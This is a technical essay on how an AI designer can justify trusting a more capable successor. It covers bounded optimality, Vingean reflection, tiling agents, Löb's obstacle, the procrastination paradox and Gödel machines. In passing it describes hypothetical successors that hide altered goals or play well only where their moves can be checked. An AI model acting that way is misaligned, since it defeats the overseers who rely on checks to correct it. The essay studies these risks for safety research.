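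The regress affects only those who want to use bounded optimality to make a decision, and leaves it intact as a standard. At some point they have to accept a check they have the resources to run, without having shown that it is the best one.

### Does the best first program settle everything?

One could object that Orseau and Ring's equation already answers the embedded designer's question, because the value of a first program includes the consequences of every successor it ever builds. Suppose the best first program installed one successor when another would have led to higher value. A program identical except for that choice would then have a higher value overall, which contradicts the assumption that the first program was the best. The best first program must therefore also choose the best successors.

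The argument is nearly correct, but it assumes that the improved program still fits into l̃ bits and that the extra code has no harmful side effects. If the improved program doesn't fit, the best first program may choose some poor successors, because the code for choosing better ones would displace more useful code. With this correction, the objection is right about which program is best.

Bounded optimality does not help a designer that has to find out which program is best. For example, a designer must install either successor X, which is worth 10, or successor Y, which is worth 4. These values follow from the successors' code and from facts the designer already knows, but the designer has not worked them out, and doing so would reduce its payoff by 1.

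| First program | Actual value | Value as the designer sees it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Install X | 10 | 7 |
| Install Y | 4 | 7 |
| Work out which is better and install it | 9 | 9 |

An outside chooser with unlimited computing power picks "install X". The designer has the same information but has not done the calculation, so it gives each successor an even chance of being the better one. It is sensible for the designer to spend 1 on working out which is better. The designer's uncertainty is usually called logical uncertainty, which Demski and Garrabrant define as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs. We can also call it computational uncertainty, because it comes from a lack of computation. Orseau and Ring's equation has no such uncertainty, because its argmax works out all the consequences and the equation doesn't count the computation this takes.

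A program that installs X gets the full 10 without having a reason for its choice. An otherwise identical program that installs Y also has no reason, and it gets 4. An embedded designer cannot learn from the equation which of these two programs it resembles. The LessWrong discussion *embedded self justification or something like that* describes a similar situation. Agents constantly rely on fast rules of thumb and have no time to justify each use by slow reasoning, though a stronger agent might be able to justify what they do.

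More computing power reduces the designer's uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Soares describes a predictor that considers every world that needs at most a certain number of steps between turns. Running through all those worlds takes the predictor more steps than that, so any world containing the predictor also exceeds the limit. The predictor therefore assigns probability zero to its own existence. An embedded designer that tried to evaluate the equation by brute force would have the same problem, because the real world would be too large to be on its list.

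The computer scientist Sanmay Das proposes a standard that a limited designer can apply more easily. He would model agents with the best known program for a problem, meaning the one we would choose if we had to hand over control of our own behaviour. A predecessor about to delegate to a successor is in a similar position. But the standard depends on what the chooser knows, so two designers could install different successors and both meet it.

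One good choice made in advance may also not be enough for the best first program. Lewandowski and colleagues note that Orseau and Ring did not address learning with limited capacity, and they study agents that are always smaller than their world. These agents pursue behaviour that grows more complex while remaining predictable from past experience. Under this objective, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. The objective was designed to reward continual adaptation, so the result does not carry over to every goal. Where it does apply, the best first program has to keep changing itself, and it repeatedly faces the problem of judging those changes.

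### Successors on new machines

Another objection is that bounded optimality cannot describe an AI that moves to better hardware. The definition compares programs that a fixed machine M can run. A successor written for a larger machine may not be among them, and then the definition assigns it no value. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a self-improving AI may want to spread itself over many computers, so that the agent is no longer a single entity. They conclude that a model tying the agent to one architecture cannot capture this.

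Treating the new machine as part of the environment answers much of the objection. Suppose the chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory is connected to a large server, and its program can send code to the server as one of its actions. The server runs the code, and the resulting games become part of the environment's history. The utility function scores that history, so the value of the original program already includes whatever the server achieves. The successor can even be larger than 8 megabytes, because a short program can generate a much longer one piece by piece or assemble it from code already on the server.

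On this reading, M limits the designer, not the successor. The best program for the server might be one that no program on the chess computer could find or generate. The designer's limits account for the difference in performance between that program and the best one the chess computer can send.

The reply still leaves M outside the world. The chess computer can stop doing anything once the server takes over, which is almost the same as switching itself off. But Russell and Subramanian's definition cannot represent someone else switching it off, or the server using its parts. Orseau and Ring's final equation covers both cases, because the first program is in an ordinary part of the world and the agent can act to improve the device that runs it.

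Their solution makes it hard to say what the agent is. Soon after the start, the boundary between agent and environment may blur or disappear, and π_t may then be little more than a window onto the part of the world that the utility function scores. Some critics find this too general. Orseau replies, in his interview with Muehlhauser, that the real world is like that. If an AI can copy itself and split into parts on many computers and robots, he asks, how could anyone identify it as a single entity? He and Ring also concede that for narrow AI their framework might be a step backward from Russell's, because it makes an agent's actions harder to reason about.

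A designer that treats the new machine as part of its environment must also predict what that machine will do, as it would predict anything else there. In the chess example, the computer must predict what the server will do. But the server is useful because it can find better moves than the computer can, and the computer cannot work out those moves in advance.

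## Trusting a successor whose actions cannot be predicted

Novelists have a similar difficulty with characters smarter than themselves. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought of following his story "Bookworm, Run!" with one about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. He never wrote it, and when he tried something like it, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, an article on the AI safety website Arbital, reprints Vinge's account along with Yudkowsky's version of the lesson, which is that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author who knew how such a character would think would have to be that smart too.

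Authors can cheat a little by spending months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, or by deciding that a clever-sounding plan works. These tricks depend on controlling the story. A program that builds a successor does not choose which problems the successor will meet, and it cannot decide that the successor's plans will work.

### The Vingean principle

In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Vinge's point to AI and called it the Vingean principle. An agent cannot predict in detail what a smarter successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares addressed this problem in *Vingean Reflection*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Its abstract, in MIRI's *New report* (2015), defines Vingean reflection as an agent's reliable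 reasoning about its future versions, even if they are far more intelligent than it is. This reasoning has to be abstract because the agent cannot predict the details of what those versions will do.

The external designer in Russell and Subramanian's theory does not face this problem, because it knows the value of every program's history without having to compute it. An embedded designer would have to work out the history, including everything the successor would do. If it knew all of those actions, it could take them itself, and would need the successor only for its speed or physical equipment, not for its judgement.

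Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, raise the same objection to backward induction, the method of solving a game by starting from the last move and working out what each player would do. To apply it to a successor, the parent agent would have to check what the successor would do in every situation, which the parent can't do.

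A designer can estimate a successor's value without predicting each of its actions. The mail sorter's designer could do this using the rules' average results on practice letters, without knowing which bin any particular letter would go to. But a designer that cannot grade its successor's answers needs another basis for its estimate.

### Expecting a win without knowing the moves

The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the 1990s. Its programmers were much weaker players and could not predict its moves, but they had good reason to expect it to win. Yudkowsky (2016) writes in *Vingean reflection* that they knew how the program searched through possible continuations, and that this justified an abstract belief that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively.

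Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* shows that this belief contains more than predictions about moves. A spectator assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. An imaginary program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The spectator has the same expectations about each program's next move but very different expectations about who will win.

Suppose, for example, that there are two possible moves. Move A gives a 0.6 chance of winning. Move B is a sacrifice that the spectator cannot analyse to the end. The spectator thinks B has a 0.2 probability of being sound, which would give a 0.9 chance of winning, and a 0.8 probability of being a blunder, which would give a 0.1 chance. Deep Blue can tell which it is, and plays B if it is sound and A otherwise. The spectator therefore expects A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and RandomBlue chooses between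 them at random with the same probabilities.

| Player | Chance of winning before the move | After playing A | After playing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| RandomBlue | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

Deep Blue's 0.66 is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9. RandomBlue's choice of B carries no information about whether the sacrifice is sound, so B is worth only 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. A surprising move is therefore bad news for the opponent when Deep Blue plays it but good news when RandomBlue does.

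A spectator playing the position alone would choose A and have a 0.6 chance of winning. Handing the game to Deep Blue raises this to 0.66, although the spectator still does not know which move it will make. But the gain depends on Deep Blue's goal. An equally skilled program whose goal was to lose would play B when it was a blunder and A when B was sound. Its chance of winning would be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20, far worse than RandomBlue's, so skill makes a program with the wrong goal more harmful. If these are the only two possibilities, the spectator should hand over the game only if the probability that the program's goal is to win is at least 0.87.

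### Knowing the code but not the move

The spectator's probability of 0.2 is odd because the rules of chess, which the spectator knows, already determine whether the sacrifice is sound. Ordinary probability theory gives every logical consequence of what someone knows a probability of 1, so a reasoner who obeys it is logically omniscient. *Belief and Incompleteness* illustrates how strange this is with a conversation between two artificial agents. They know the rules of chess, conclude that they must therefore know whether White can force a win, and decide there is no reason to play.

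Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Probability theory can represent uncertainty about which machine is in the box, but not the uncertainty of a reasoner who has the machine's full plans and still doesn't know where the ball will come out. A designer with a finished successor has this second kind of uncertainty, which is computational.

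Bayesian decision theory, which combines such probabilities with utilities, therefore does not help the designer decide whether to trust a program whose moves it cannot predict. The theory describes a designer who knows every move as soon as it knows the program, and such a designer would gain nothing from the program's better judgement. This is why Fallenstein and Soares hold that expected utility maximisation, as usually understood, fails to reflect the Vingean principle.

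The formula for expected utility gave sensible values above, 0.66 and 0.87. What is missing is an account of where a limited reasoner should get a number like 0.2, and when it should rely on it. Soares and Fallenstein describe one approach, in which the reasoner treats any assignment of true and false to sentences as possible until it finds a contradiction. The reasoner also needs starting probabilities for these assignments. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a desirable set of starting probabilities in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in the same year that no computation can approximate it. Logical induction, a later method, makes more progress on this problem.

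### How much can a designer foresee?

The Vingean principle is about what a designer can work out before it has to decide. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks whether someone could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by doing all its calculations by hand. With unlimited paper and time, someone could. But suppose a successor runs the same kind of program as its predecessor, 1,000 times faster, and thinks for three minutes a move. The predecessor would need 50 hours to reproduce each move and 83 days for a 40-move game, and it would also have to know the opponent's replies.

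It also fails in simple, closed domains. In noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so no program can surprise them by playing better. Most real tasks fall between this and chess, and a designer can predict its successor's behaviour in some situations but not others.

Such partial prediction adds little to the direct case for delegating, because a successor is most useful where the designer has the most trouble predicting its actions. If the spectator could fully analyse half of all sacrifices, it could play those positions as well as Deep Blue does, and the whole advantage of handing over the game would come from the other half.

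The positions the designer can analyse are still useful as evidence. A program that aimed to lose would reveal this at the first of them if it treated them like all the others, but one that played well only where its moves could be checked would pass every time. To draw a conclusion about the unchecked positions, the designer needs a reason to think that the same process produces the moves in both kinds of position, which is again a belief about the program's general properties.

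A designer can also verify that behaviour stays within limits without predicting it. Soares and Fallenstein think existing methods of program verification could ensure that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that verifying an artificial general running an entire war would be a different problem. The general has more freedom and will find strategies that nobody anticipated. A proof that a chess program never makes an illegal move would exclude some defective programs, but not one that chooses legal moves that lose.

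### What would justify trust

A justification that respects the Vingean principle has to mention the successor's actions without naming any of them. In tiling agents theory, this becomes a rule that the successor's observations, internal states and actions may appear only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every" and "there is". A designer may use a statement of this form:

For every observation o and every action a, if the successor responds to o with a, then a is at least as good as the default.

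The designer's argument for trusting a successor may not use a list of how the successor responds to each observation. The claim that the successor can be trusted covers situations the designer has never imagined, and the designer could in principle establish it from how the successor chooses, for example from the fact that the successor acts only after a certain kind of check.

Programmers may be able to use this kind of guarantee for existing software. Reflective programs, which can inspect and modify themselves, are hard to analyse because their rules can change while they run. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that we can still establish properties of the whole system if we require each modification to carry a proof. People can then rely on the system without foreseeing its modifications, as long as they understand those properties and the proof requirement.

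More ordinary decisions involve the same form of reasoning. A chess player who considers thinking for another minute cannot know what the extra thoughts will be, or there would be no need to have them. Yudkowsky notes that the player would still refuse the extra minute if it expected to spend it trying to lose. In this sense, every agent that plans only partway and leaves the rest to its later self relies on a little Vingean reflection.

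An account of justified trust must also give grounds for rejecting some successors. A designer that approved every successor would satisfy the rule about quantifiers but would eventually install the program that aims to lose. Rejecting every successor would prevent this, but the designer would never improve. Avoiding both failures is surprisingly hard. Demski and Garrabrant mention two known problems. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning become inconsistent (the Löbian obstacle), while agents that trust them for no reason may put off a task forever (the procrastination paradox).

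### Is self-improvement a special problem?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts that this problem needs its own theory. His essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, on Arbital, imagines an agent A that shares our values and estimates every quantity as well as we do. One such quantity is how good the world would be if another agent, B, existed, where B may be a new design or a later version of A. If A does not predictably overestimate or underestimate such quantities, it will give B's existence the right weight. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that if they don't, they can probably leave it safely to such an AI.

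One objection is that a long series of redesigns requires much more confidence in each step than ordinary judgement provides. If each change independently has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, ten changes have about a 90% chance of all succeeding. For a billion changes to have the same chance, the risk from each would have to be about one in ten billion, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that confident without something like proof.

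Christiano thinks the relevant number of successive improvements is closer to ten. Ten improvements of 30% multiply a system's efficiency by more than 13, and by then the AI is so much better at design that its earlier work is obsolete. Saving up small changes until they total 30% would slow progress by less than a quarter. Older versions can also monitor newer ones. He expects few programming errors of the most dangerous kind, which would change a system's goals and give it a motive to hide the change, while leaving it behaving almost as intended.

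This is a strong reply to the worry about billions of steps, but it relies on each generation being able to judge the next. Ten large steps involve bigger gaps in ability between generations than a thousand small ones, and supervision by the older version is weakest where the newer one has improved most. A system can also go wrong without any change in its goals. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) includes a result in which such a system's true score falls because its objective differs from the proxy that stands in for it.

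Another objection is that if the builders of the first AI leave out some valid pattern of reasoning, the AI might regard that pattern as a mistake and build successors that reject it too. Christiano replies that any effective reasoner will adopt whatever patterns lead to correct predictions, as people did when they developed logic and mathematics. He adds that people trust themselves because they have seen how often they were right, not because of an axiom, and that they treat their own judgement much like a wise colleague's, as evidence that can be outweighed. This seems right about people, but a record of past success is weaker support for a successor meant to handle problems that no earlier version could.

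Soares and Fallenstein concede in a footnote that an agent that reasoned perfectly about the consequences of what it knows would also reason well about building successors. They also accept that early advanced systems could do some of the remaining research, if people can trust that research enough. They still favor working on the problem in advance because people are fallible and everything later depends on this one step. They also think it is risky to delegate a task before understanding what the task is. Someone who has probability theory can ask a machine for better approximations to it. Asking for "good ways to revise how confident you are" without that theory would be much riskier, because nobody could say what counts as a good answer.

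So the two sides mainly disagree about how anyone would know that they had built agent A. Christiano assumes that A has our values and that its estimates are as good as ours, including its estimates about B. But an AI might estimate well in most areas and badly about its successor, where it has little experience and an error would do the most harm. General competence makes this less likely but does not rule it out. If people decide whether to let an AI redesign itself, they need reason to think that its judgement about its successor is reliable.

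An AI that recognised the danger might decline to go ahead. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that the familiar reasons for people to fear more capable AI systems apply equally to an AI considering self-improvement, and that such AIs will probably avoid it. Salib allows that some AIs may be able to improve themselves without the abilities needed to see the risk. Christiano's assumption about A would be false for these AIs.

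Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute describes automated research and development as the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up the development of better AI. It says self-transforming agents have "no natural role" in this process. If Drexler is right, the designer and the successor will usually be separate systems, and people or other programs will be able to inspect the successor. No system will have to approve its own replacement, but someone will still have to approve systems whose actions they cannot predict.

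For designers that reason about a successor in the abstract, Soares and Fallenstein suggest starting with formal logic. People already use it for software that must be extremely reliable, such as autopilots, and an AI might reserve a similar method for its riskiest changes while using looser reasoning for everything else. Fallenstein and Soares think it unlikely that real agents will base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They studied such agents because, in 2015, proof seemed to be the best available formal model of this reasoning.

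## Proving that a successor is safe: tiling agents and Löb's theorem

The designer in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper on tiling agents has a goal and a formal theory T, and it takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action will achieve the goal. If the goal is to win a chess game, it may play a move or hand the game over to another program only if it can prove that doing so leads to a win.

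The designer does not know the other program's moves, so it cannot prove this by checking them one by one. If the other program follows the same rule, the designer can see this in the program's code and conclude that for every move the program plays, there is a proof in T that the move wins. The designer must then infer "this move wins" from "there is a proof that this move wins", but a designer that does all its reasoning in T cannot make that inference in general.

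According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, proof is meant to keep the risk of catastrophe from building up over many redesigns. If T's axioms are true, they remain true for every redesign, so people can put most of their effort into checking them once. Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world but consider it a natural one for reasoning about source code.

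### A default action and a suggestion

Fallenstein and Soares replace the all-or-nothing goal with expected utility. Their agent makes one observation, o, and takes one action. It has three parts:

- The fallback policy gives a default action for every observation. The default could simply be to do nothing.
- The suggester looks for something better. It either reports failure or returns an action a together with a proof in T.
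- The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a, and otherwise it takes the default action.

The proof has to establish that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)),

where EU is expected utility. Fallenstein and Soares call this the target theorem. The agent needs a definition of EU but never has to calculate it, because a proof can show that one quantity is at least as large as another without working out either.

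The suggester can be capable without being trustworthy, because the agent ignores any harmful proposal that comes without a valid proof. As long as T is sound, the agent never does worse than its fallback policy. Fallenstein and Soares connect this to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's hope for an AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The suggester makes the agent probably beneficial, and the fallback policy makes it almost certainly not destructive.

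### Approving a successor of the same kind

Suppose the suggester proposes an action that installs a new agent with the same three parts. The successor has its own fallback policy and suggester, and its verifier checks proofs in a theory T′. To approve it, the current agent must prove the target theorem for the action of installing it. The argument has six steps, and the agent has to carry out all of them in T:

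1. As before, the value of installing the successor is the utility of a breakdown plus the expected utility of its response to each observation o′, all weighted by probability.
2. If the successor always used its own fallback policy, this value would be at least as high as that of the current agent's default action.
3. For every o′, either the successor takes its default action, or T′ proves that its response is at least as good as that default.
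4. **Whatever T′ proves about these comparisons is true.**
5. So for every o′, the successor's response is at least as good as its default action.
6. So installing the successor is at least as good as the current agent's default action. This is the target theorem.

The first two steps are assumptions about the environment. The third follows from the successor's code, which allows no other outcome. None of the steps specifies a particular response, so the argument satisfies the Vingean principle.

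The earlier example of a successor that may break down shows how much depends on step 4. A breakdown had probability 0.1 and utility 0.2, and each of two observations had probability 0.45. Leaving the old code in place was worth 0.6. Suppose the new fallback policy's response is worth 0.7 for either observation. Step 2 then holds, because 0.02 + 0.315 + 0.315 = 0.65. If step 4 also holds, the successor is worth at least 0.65. If step 4 fails, the successor might act on a proof of something false and choose responses worth only 0.1, which would reduce its value to 0.11.

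The people who build the first agent can take step 4 because they believe that T is sound, which T does not prove. Fallenstein and Soares wanted the agent to be able to justify its successor with the same argument its builders used to justify the agent.

### Löb's theorem

The natural choice is to let the successor keep the same theory, so that T′ is T. Step 4 then requires T to prove its own soundness, at least for comparisons between responses. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows what happens if it does. For any theory T with enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs:

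If T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ", then T proves φ.

So T can certify that a proof of φ would be reliable only if it already proves φ. The argument for this uses a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's numbering makes it possible to construct a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable in T, then φ". Now assume that T proves "if φ is provable, then φ". T can reason as follows:

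1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then φ" is provable too, because the two are equivalent.
2. It is also provable that L is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical and T can reproduce the check.
3. Putting these together, φ is provable. So if L is provable, φ is provable.
4. By the assumption, if φ is provable, then φ. So if L is provable, then φ.
5. But that is what L states, so T has now proved L.
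6. Since T has proved L, it can also prove that L is provable. By step 4, it can therefore prove φ.

Taking φ to be 0 = 1 gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" means that T is consistent, so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

For the agent, φ is the claim that a certain response is at least as good as the default. If T could prove step 4 for every such claim, it would prove all of those claims, including, in the example, that a response worth 0.1 is at least as good as one worth 0.7. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the new fallback policy would then be provably the worst possible.

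Suppose instead that the agent uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally assume to be consistent. Then it cannot prove step 4, so it cannot use the argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, rules out successors that use their own judgement. The agent can still approve a successor that always follows its fallback policy, because step 4 is unnecessary in that case.

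Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) describes a milder case. A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems, using the same theory. The assistant reports that it has proved some sentence A, and the machine may act if A is true. The report shows only that A is provable, so the machine has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although the result is never in doubt. A machine may also be able to show by a short argument that it could prove A, even when the proof is too long to write out.

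If the machine has the assistant's proof, it can check it, though this is tedious. But the predecessor has to decide before the successor's proofs exist, so, as Weaver notes, it has to accept in advance every judgement the successor might make.

### The button that nobody presses

If we give the agent step 4 as an extra axiom, the contradiction could matter in practice, as the procrastination paradox shows. In the paradox, an agent's only goal is to press a button, and it does not care when. On each turn it can press the button or wait. If it waits, the same program faces the same choice on the next turn.

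Pressing the button is the default action and is worth 1. Waiting is worth as much as the agent's choice on the next turn. The agent can reason that on the next turn it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing. If its proofs are reliable, the next turn is worth at least 1 either way, so waiting now is at least as good as pressing now.

The verifier accepts this argument and will accept it again on every later turn. Each decision to wait relies on the next decision being a good one. If the suggester keeps proposing to wait, the agent never presses the button and achieves nothing.

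The argument works only if there is no deadline and delay doesn't reduce the value of acting. If each turn of waiting reduced the value by a tenth, waiting could be worth at most 0.9. If turn 10 were the last chance to act, waiting on turn 10 would be worth 0. But many long-term goals do leave room for a little more delay, and an agent could always use it to design a slightly better successor first.

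An agent that uses ZFC does not have this problem, because it cannot prove that its next turn will go well and so presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. An agent needs step 4 to trust a good successor enough to install it, but step 4 also lets the agent put off the task forever. A solution has to allow the first and prevent the second, which is hard because both involve relying on a later program of the same kind.

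The informal argument about the button applies to any agent that trusts its successor's reasoning strongly enough, even if the agent doesn't use formal proofs. Versions of it also cause problems for two separate attempts to avoid the obstacle, one of which uses probabilities instead of proofs.

### Trust that runs out or covers less

One way to make step 4 provable is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ with the added axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. After seven rewrites the current agent uses T₀, and the argument cannot justify another. In the button example, an agent that starts with T₇ could wait at most seven times before pressing.

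Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would only postpone the end of the sequence. Each successor also has fewer axioms than its predecessor, so it cannot justify some actions that its predecessor could. A designer usually wants a more capable successor, but here it has to accept one that can prove less.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of theories in which each theory supports trust in the next. But these theories prove that some stronger theory, such as standard set theory, is inconsistent, a claim few mathematicians believe. Benja Fallenstein then constructed an infinite sequence in which every theory is sound. Each theory proves that the next one is right, but only about statements of the form "for every number n, a certain computer check succeeds". If the environment is computable, one such statement is "for every n, the AI has not destroyed the world by time n".

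Because the sequence never ends, an agent can justify an unlimited series of rewrites. The restriction on statements is a drawback, but it also prevents an agent from using this kind of trust to justify putting off pressing the button. "The agent will press the button at some time" does not have the required form, since no finite period of waiting could show it to be false.

Expected utility can fit the restriction if later steps count for less. Suppose the steps have weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and utility on each step is between 0 and 1. After three steps, the remaining steps can add at most ⅛ to the total. One plan is at least as good as another exactly when, at every pair of cut-off points, the first plan's total so far plus the most it could still gain is at least the second plan's total so far. A computer can check each pair, provided the weights, their total and the expected utilities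 are all computable fractions. Fallenstein and Soares use this to derive a result like their original one. However, this does not help a designer that cannot compute its expected utilities even in principle.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other method, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same theory. It adds a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified number. Under a new axiom, if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. When a successor proves an action safe for κ steps, its predecessor can conclude that the action is safe for at least κ − 1 steps. This is enough to approve the successor as long as κ is positive.

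Someone reasoning from outside the theory can show that it is consistent however large κ is, so the agents are safe for any number of steps, but the agents themselves can never conclude this. They reason as if their trust might run out at some unknown point, and it is hard to say what κ would mean to an agent that really believed the theory.

### Letting the successor think but not act

Weaver instead weakens the claim that the agent has to prove. He adds a predicate, "assertible", which roughly means that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. A theory with this predicate can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. It avoids the contradiction because it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". It also does not assume that every sentence is either true or false for statements that use the predicate.

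Weaver then adds a licensing rule that whenever A would permit an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. This lets the machine act on its assistant's report without checking the proof. The rule also covers cases where the machine can prove "either A is true or A is provable" but can't prove either half, because each half implies that A is assertible. A rule that only let the machine act whenever A is provable would leave it unable to act in such cases. Weaver also shows that if the underlying theory of arithmetic is sound, the new theory never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

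This works for a successor that does not act on its own. Weaver suggests restricting the second agent to proving theorems, or limiting which parts of its own code a self-modifying machine may rewrite. The designer then gains better reasoning while the old program keeps control of the decisions. That would be a good compromise for many tasks, but the old program may be too slow to make those decisions, or too limited to choose which theorems the second agent should prove.

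If the second agent has to act, Weaver offers only what he calls a nonstandard solution. It assigns each agent an unspecified number, one larger than its successor's. An agent acts if it can show that its goal is assertible that many times over, meaning assertible that it is assertible, and so on. These numbers cannot have definite values, because no sequence of ordinary whole numbers can decrease forever. Weaver thinks the problem as posed probably has no standard solution.

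Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, later proposed changing the logic of belief. The logics that philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists commonly use to model rational agents generally assume that what an agent knows is true, or that its beliefs do not contradict each other. They also include or imply positive introspection, which means that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. If such an agent can consider sentences like "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2", Löb's theorem applies to its beliefs and leads to a contradiction.

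Ahrenbach offers two logics that avoid this by dropping positive introspection. In these logics, an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it, which seems reasonable for people but is less helpful for an agent that acts on proofs. In the argument for Löb's theorem, positive introspection corresponds to step 2, the claim that if L is provable, then it is provable that L is provable. For theories like ZFC, this is a fact about how proof works, so a designer cannot remove it. Ahrenbach also does not show that an agent could use these logics to approve a successor.

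### Self-replacing software in a theorem prover

Fallenstein later worked on a software version with the computer scientist Ramana Kumar. They used HOL4, a program that helps people write and check proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gives the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version.

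If updates must leave the replacement mechanism unchanged, the problem is manageable. The system can require a proof that each update is safe until the next replacement, and check that the update contains the same proof checker. People then have to verify only once that the checker is sound and that its proofs lead to true conclusions. This resembles Weaver's suggestion to make part of the code off limits.

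If updates can change the mechanism itself, the system needs a form of trust that it can use repeatedly. Fallenstein and Kumar work with two copies of the logic, an inner one and an outer one that reasons about the inner one's proofs. Their software proves statements in the outer logic of the form "if the inner logic proves φ, then φ". By Gödel's theorem, the outer logic needs an extra assumption for this, so they assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size so large that it can't be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer, smaller sets. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes part of the advance as deriving a model of set theory, which Kumar's earlier work had needed, from a simpler axiom.

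One such assumption pays for one act of trust, because the inner logic cannot use it again. To allow a series of updates, Fallenstein and Kumar assume t of these cardinals, each larger than the one before. Before installing an update, the system requires a proof in the inner logic of this statement:

For every t, if there are t nested cardinals of this kind, the update and its replacements are safe for t further updates.

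The outer logic needs one additional cardinal to trust that proof, so it can conclude that the update is safe for t further updates if there are t + 1 cardinals. But installing the update counts as one of the updates for which the original system had to be safe. The two changes cancel out, so each new version can use the same requirement for its own replacements. Fallenstein and Kumar call this model polymorphism. People who rely on the first system still have to believe that there are enough cardinals for every t. A stronger axiom that set theorists often study would guarantee this, but the system cannot prove it.

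The software that produces these proofs has about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proof. It does not include a working self-modifying agent. Kumar's team later tried to apply the method to toy agents in a simulated setting called Botworld. Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, reports Kumar's view that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection was a massive undertaking. The team built much of the necessary infrastructure and learned more about what a full proof and a prototype agent would require.

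The problem is much easier if a successor does not have to be stronger, as in another theorem prover, Milawa. It can replace its entire proof checker given a proof that the new checker accepts only statements the old one could already prove. The new checker can be faster, but it cannot prove anything new. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that an extensible version of HOL could instead require a proof that the new checker is sound, which would allow the new checker to prove more.

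### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for a program that improves itself by proof predates all of this work. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a computer that rewrites any part of its code as soon as it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program works on the task while another searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the environment and the utility function. The machine can also rewrite this proof search.

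The target theorem for a Gödel machine is that switching to a new program now has higher utility than leaving the old one running. The old program would keep searching, so the utility of leaving it running includes the improvements it might find later. Suppose that utility is 0.6, including the chance of a better rewrite tomorrow. A proof that switching now has utility above 0.6 then shows that switching is better than waiting for that rewrite.

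Schmidhuber's later paper, also called *Gödel Machines*, bases a "global optimality theorem" on this point. According to the theorem, any rewrite the machine carries out is better than waiting for an alternative, as long as the axioms are consistent. Consistency does not seem to be enough, because consistent but unsound axioms could prove a false claim about which program is better. The guarantee requires sound axioms, at least for target theorems.

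The optimality is also relative to the initial search, so the machine may not find the best program its hardware could run. If it starts with a poor search method or weak axioms, there may be a much better program that its search never finds or that it cannot prove to be better.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a Gödel machine as an agent that has a suggester and a verifier, and whose fallback policy is to remain a Gödel machine. They argue that the Löbian obstacle affects it in two ways. First, suppose the proposed program is another Gödel machine that uses the same axioms. To show that the new machine will do well, the current one has to show, as in step 4, that the new machine's later rewrites will be improvements and not just that they will come with proofs.

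The second difficulty comes from the default of carrying on. To prove that a rewrite is strictly better, the machine needs an upper limit on how well it would do by carrying on. But the machine cannot prove that its axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, its verifier might accept any program, and by luck this could be the best possible one. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that the rewrite is better. A simple default such as doing nothing avoids this difficulty, because its value does not depend on future proofs.

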